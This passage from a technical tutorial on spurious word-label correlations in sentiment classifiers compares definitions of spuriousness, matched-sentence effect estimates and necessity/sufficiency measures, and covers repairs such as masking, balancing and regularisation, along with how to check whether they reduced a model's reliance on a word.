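| SST-2 | After synonym swaps | 40% | 32% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Importance only | 10% | 18% |
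| Yelp restaurant reviews | After comparing datasets | 40% | 30% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | After synonym swaps | 60% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | Importance only | 70% | 78% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | After comparing datasets | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | After synonym swaps | 100% | 100% |

Crowdworkers still judged about two thirds of the final 50 words on SST-2 to be genuine, so the output is a list of candidates to inspect. Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference. The share of spurious words on SST-2 went from 40% to 30% in the top 10 and from 32% to 34% in the top 50.

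Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a dataset with a known shortcut, where the task is to tell surgeons from physicians and gender strongly predicts the occupation. The top ten tokens included six of the twelve known gender words, among them "she", "her" and "his". These are function words, so the method can find a shortcut among function words.

The word "and" is harder to judge by comparing datasets. If reviewers of films and restaurants both use it to join compliments, it will score about equally in the two datasets and appear genuine. A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses the word, because the score's sign comes from the prediction for the whole sentence. A token that gets some attention wherever it appears will score higher if it occurs more often in sentences that the model classifies as positive.

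A linear model's occlusion score for "and" is 0.81 in every sentence that contains it, whatever the labels in the second dataset, so the score doesn't show whether the correlation transfers. A simpler way to check is to count how often the word appears with each label in the second dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states that "and" goes with the positive label in IMDB but not in Amazon's Kindle book reviews, though it gives no counts.

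The synonym step also needs adapting because WordNet, one of its sources, doesn't cover conjunctions. Someone has to choose the replacements for "and" by hand. For a weak cue, the logit shift is also a better measure than accuracy.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, whether the word is "and", "excellent", "not" or "Spielberg". Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this groups together correlations that behave very differently.

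A word is uninformative if its presence doesn't change the probability of the label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word never changes the label. We can measure informativeness by counting, but invariance requires a judgement about how an edit would affect the label.

His example is a small artificial language whose sentences have three parts, such as "the pizza / turned out to be / delicious". The sentiment depends only on the last two parts. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 60% of the sentences about pizza are positive, then "pizza" is informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change any sentence's sentiment.

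Negation works differently. Suppose 5% of positive sentences negate a criticism ("wasn't disappointing"), 20% of negative ones negate a compliment ("wasn't great"), and the rest use plain praise or criticism. If the classes are equal in size, only 20% of sentences with a negation are positive, while 83% of those with a word of praise are. Both kinds of word are informative, although the language isn't biased in any ordinary sense. Both would be uninformative only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contained a negation. Even then, removing "wasn't" from a sentence would reverse its sentiment.

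Hardly any real dataset could meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues, and meeting it wouldn't show which words matter to the label. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that help predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it, and says that finding them requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the yes-or-no property with two probabilities. For a word $w$ and a label $y$:

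$$\text{PN} = P(\text{label changes if } w \text{ is replaced} \mid w \text{ present, label } y)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ if } w \text{ is added} \mid w \text{ absent, label not } y)$$

PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency. One definition of a word's spuriousness is $1 - \text{PS}$. A word with low PN and low PS is irrelevant, and the model should ignore it. Even a perfect reader needs a word with high PN and low PS, but only in combination with other words.

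To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature, used RoBERTa to replace it with something else and relabelled the result themselves. In inference data, their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. These estimates are rough because they used only 20 examples. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true value of up to about 14%.

The next table applies the three positions to sentiment. The entries for "and" and "excellent" extend the definitions, since neither paper classifies those words.

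| Word | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | Spurious | Informative, label nearly invariant: a target for removal | Low necessity, low sufficiency: irrelevant |
| excellent | Spurious | Informative, label not invariant: legitimate | Fairly high sufficiency: only slightly spurious |
| not | Spurious | Informative, label not invariant: legitimate | High necessity, low sufficiency: needed, but not enough alone |
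| Spielberg | Spurious | Informative, label invariant: a target for removal | Low necessity, low sufficiency: irrelevant |

All three definitions classify "and" and the director's name the same way. The label is only nearly invariant to "and" because the effect of replacing it depends on the new word. For example, "slow but moving" is a little more favorable to a film than "slow and moving".

The positions differ most in practice on the word "not". A developer who follows Gardner and colleagues would want data in which "not" predicts nothing, while Joshi and colleagues expect removing it to change a good model's output. Eisenstein points out that neither informativeness nor invariance separates a negated verb from an adjective, even though only the adjective expresses sentiment by itself. Being a function word is therefore not a sufficient reason to call a token spurious.

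The last two definitions need a label for the edited text, and no dataset contains one. In the Pang and Lee sentences, the original label comes from the reviewer's verdict on the whole film, so editing one sentence cannot change it. A reader has to relabel both the original and the edited sentence by the sentiment each expresses.

### Estimating a word's effect from matched sentences

Relabelling takes time, and existing sentences can partly replace it. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. To estimate this, they remove the word from a sentence and keep up to five words on either side. They then search the dataset for the most similar context around a different word, using BERT embeddings to measure similarity. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, and $s^*$ for the best match to sentence $s$, the word's average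 effect over its $N$ sentences is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", is negative, so this pair contributes 2 to the effect of "refreshing". A sentence ending "under the direction of spielberg" and its match, ending "under the direction of kevin", are both positive, so that pair contributes 0 to the effect of "spielberg".

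Some words have no close match, so the estimates of their effects are unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore train a second classifier on each word's average effect, the similarity of its matches and its weight in the original model. People had labelled 90 of the film-review words as spurious and 174 as genuine. Given a random spurious word and a random genuine one, the classifier ranked them correctly 78% of the time for film reviews and 66% for Kindle reviews. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it got 74% on films and 70% on books, so a developer could reuse labels from another domain.

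The similarity of the matches had a larger weight in this classifier (1.3) than the average effect (0.8). Genuine words tended to have close matches, but this correlation doesn't explain why a word is genuine. It may not hold for "and", which should be easy to match because it occurs in so many contexts.

### Why a genuine word can have a small effect

Even a good estimate of the average effect can mislead. Cheng and colleagues estimated the effects of sentiment words in Kindle reviews, grouping sentences by how many other sentiment words they contained. The surplus in the first column is the number of other words with the same sentiment minus the number with the opposite sentiment.

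| Surplus | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

In "this movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" leaves a sentence that is still positive. A developer who calls every word with an effect below 0.3 spurious would keep "excellent" in plain sentences and reject it in enthusiastic ones. (These are comparisons between existing sentences. Nobody added words to the same sentence, so other differences between the groups may contribute.)

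Occlusion has the same problem because it also measures the effect of removing one word while keeping the rest. Take a linear model with no intercept in which every word of praise has a weight of 1.44, the weight of "excellent" in the earlier example. The second column below shows how much deleting one of these words lowers the probability of "positive".

| Other words of praise | Occlusion, probability | Occlusion, logit | PN | PS |
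|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.44 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The low scores correctly describe the effect of removing one word, but they don't show that the model ignores "excellent". As with the earlier saturation gaps, explaining the logit solves the problem unless the network saturates before the logit. In that case, the developer has to delete all the praise at once or test sentences in which "excellent" is the only sentiment word. "And" needs the same care because it often appears alongside a lot of praise.

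Cheng and colleagues propose ranking words by necessity and sufficiency instead of the average effect. They assume that a word never pushes the label in one direction in some texts and in the opposite direction in others. For a positive word, let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive label with the word present and $p_0$ the probability in the same context without it. Their formulas then simplify to

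$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Necessity and sufficiency both have the effect as their numerator. In an enthusiastic sentence $p_1$ is close to 1, so necessity shrinks along with the effect, as the table shows. Sufficiency does not shrink in the same way, because its denominator shrinks too. Any advantage in such sentences therefore comes from sufficiency, although Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they weighted the two equally.

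The formulas also depend on a fair comparison between contexts. With the raw counts from the fictitious dataset, $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_0 = 0.4$ for "and", so necessity and sufficiency are both one third. In the version where praise explains the whole correlation, both values fall to zero when we compare only sentences with praise, or only sentences without it. The assumption about direction fails for "not", as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the method can't classify one of the words for which it would be most useful.

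### Odd-looking words that have a reason

Some predictive words look spurious only to people who don't know the subject. For example, a classifier of car-product reviews might rely on "fit". The word is neutral by definition, but buyers judge a floor mat or a wiper blade largely by whether it fits the car. If satisfied buyers write "perfect fit" and disappointed ones more often write about returns, "fit" will predict positive reviews because it reflects what buyers thought of the product.

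Such a word can fail several of the tests above. It will probably lose its importance in film reviews, and someone who sees it on a list without context may mark it as spurious. Wang and Culotta give the example of "typo", which is a complaint in e-book reviews but is missing from general lists of sentiment words. Classifiers restricted to words from such lists scored about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than those built with Wang and Culotta's method.

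Human labels for shortcuts can be wrong for the same reason. Crowdworkers for Wang and colleagues confirmed "recycled" as a shortcut in film reviews, where it may well be a complaint about an unoriginal plot, and "watering" in restaurant reviews, where it probably comes from "mouth-watering".

Reading a sample of 20 or 30 sentences containing the word from each class usually shows whether it belongs to a recurring phrase. For "fit", the developer can then change the fact that the word reports, from "fits my car" to "doesn't fit my car", and ask a reader who knows the product whether the verdict changes. If it does, using the word is justified, though the model still has to handle the negation. The developer can't make a comparable edit for "and", because it doesn't report a fact about the film.

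### Repairing the model

If the model relies on a token whose correlation with sentiment is spurious, the simplest repair is to remove the token and retrain. Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts during training. The accuracy of a model trained on kitchen reviews and tested on SST-2 rose from 71.5% to 72.8%. When the model was trained on SST-2, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen reviews and fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews.

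Averages can hide how a repair affects each group. In the occupation data, masking the gender words during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9. But accuracy fell for both groups, from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and slightly for men.

Wang and Culotta split their test sentences by whether the correlation helps or misleads the classifier. A negative sentence with "spielberg" belongs to the misleading group. For that group, removing the spurious words raised the score, again the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, by up to 20 points on films and 30 on books. It lowered the score for the other group by about 20 points, and because that group was larger, the overall score fell. A repair can therefore work as intended and still lower the score on an ordinary test set.

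Balancing the data is a gentler option, but it can make a model rely on a token it previously ignored. To balance "and" in the fictitious dataset, a developer could discard a third of the positive sentences that contain it and a third of the negative ones that don't, leaving 1,000 sentences in each of the four combinations of word and label. In the version where praise explains the correlation, the model gave "and" a weight of zero before balancing. Afterward, 57% of the sentences with both praise and "and" are positive, compared with 75% of those with praise alone, so retraining gives "and" a weight of −0.81. Developers should therefore run the reliance test before attempting any repair.

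It also matters whether a flagged token is irrelevant to the label or necessary for determining it. Joshi and colleagues balanced natural language inference data for a planted "!!", which is irrelevant, and for word overlap, which is necessary. Models trained on sentences with "!!" did about as well on sentences without it, and vice versa. Models trained on high-overlap sentences did badly on low-overlap ones, although the labels were balanced in both groups. When the researchers erased word overlap from the model's internal representation, accuracy dropped sharply on examples where overlap suggests the wrong label. If a sentiment model relies on "and" or a director's name, it is reasonable to balance the data for that word or remove it. Handling "not" correctly instead requires more examples of how negation combines with other words.

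Another approach changes the training instead of the data. Chew and colleagues (2024) look at a token's neighbourhood, the words with the most similar internal representations. Fine-tuning on a spurious correlation can move a neutral word's representation towards those of sentiment words. Their regularisation penalises such changes to keep the representations close to those of the original language model.

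### Whether a lower score shows lower reliance

After the repair, the developer will probably rerun the importance measure and find a lower score for "and". The score can fall even if the model relies on the word as much as before.

If the new model is more confident, every gradient score computed from the probability shrinks. When a text's logit rises from 3 to 5, the score of a word with the same weight falls to about a seventh of what it was.

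Training that changes the embeddings can also change the gradient norm without changing the model's predictions. If every embedding doubles in length and the next layer's weights halve, the predictions stay the same, but the gradient norm at every token halves. Input times gradient doesn't change, because the doubled embedding cancels the halved gradient.

Removing the token guarantees that it gets no score, but the model can use other tokens in its place. "Both" and "also" lean positive in IMDB too, and a mask in place of "and" may be easy to recognise. The same caution applies to checking a token's neighbours after neighbourhood-based regularisation, because the training directly targeted what the check measures.

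Repeating the edits on both models gives better evidence. The developer should use the same sentences and swaps, report the change in the logit separately for each class, and divide it by the spread of each model's logits in case their scale has changed. Several training runs of each model show how much of the difference is due to chance. For "and", the sentences to check are negative ones that contain it and positive ones that don't. If the model has stopped using the word as a sign of praise, the swaps should change its output no more than the control edits do, and it should make fewer errors on those sentences. If only the importance score has changed, the model may still rely on the word even though the importance map no longer shows it.
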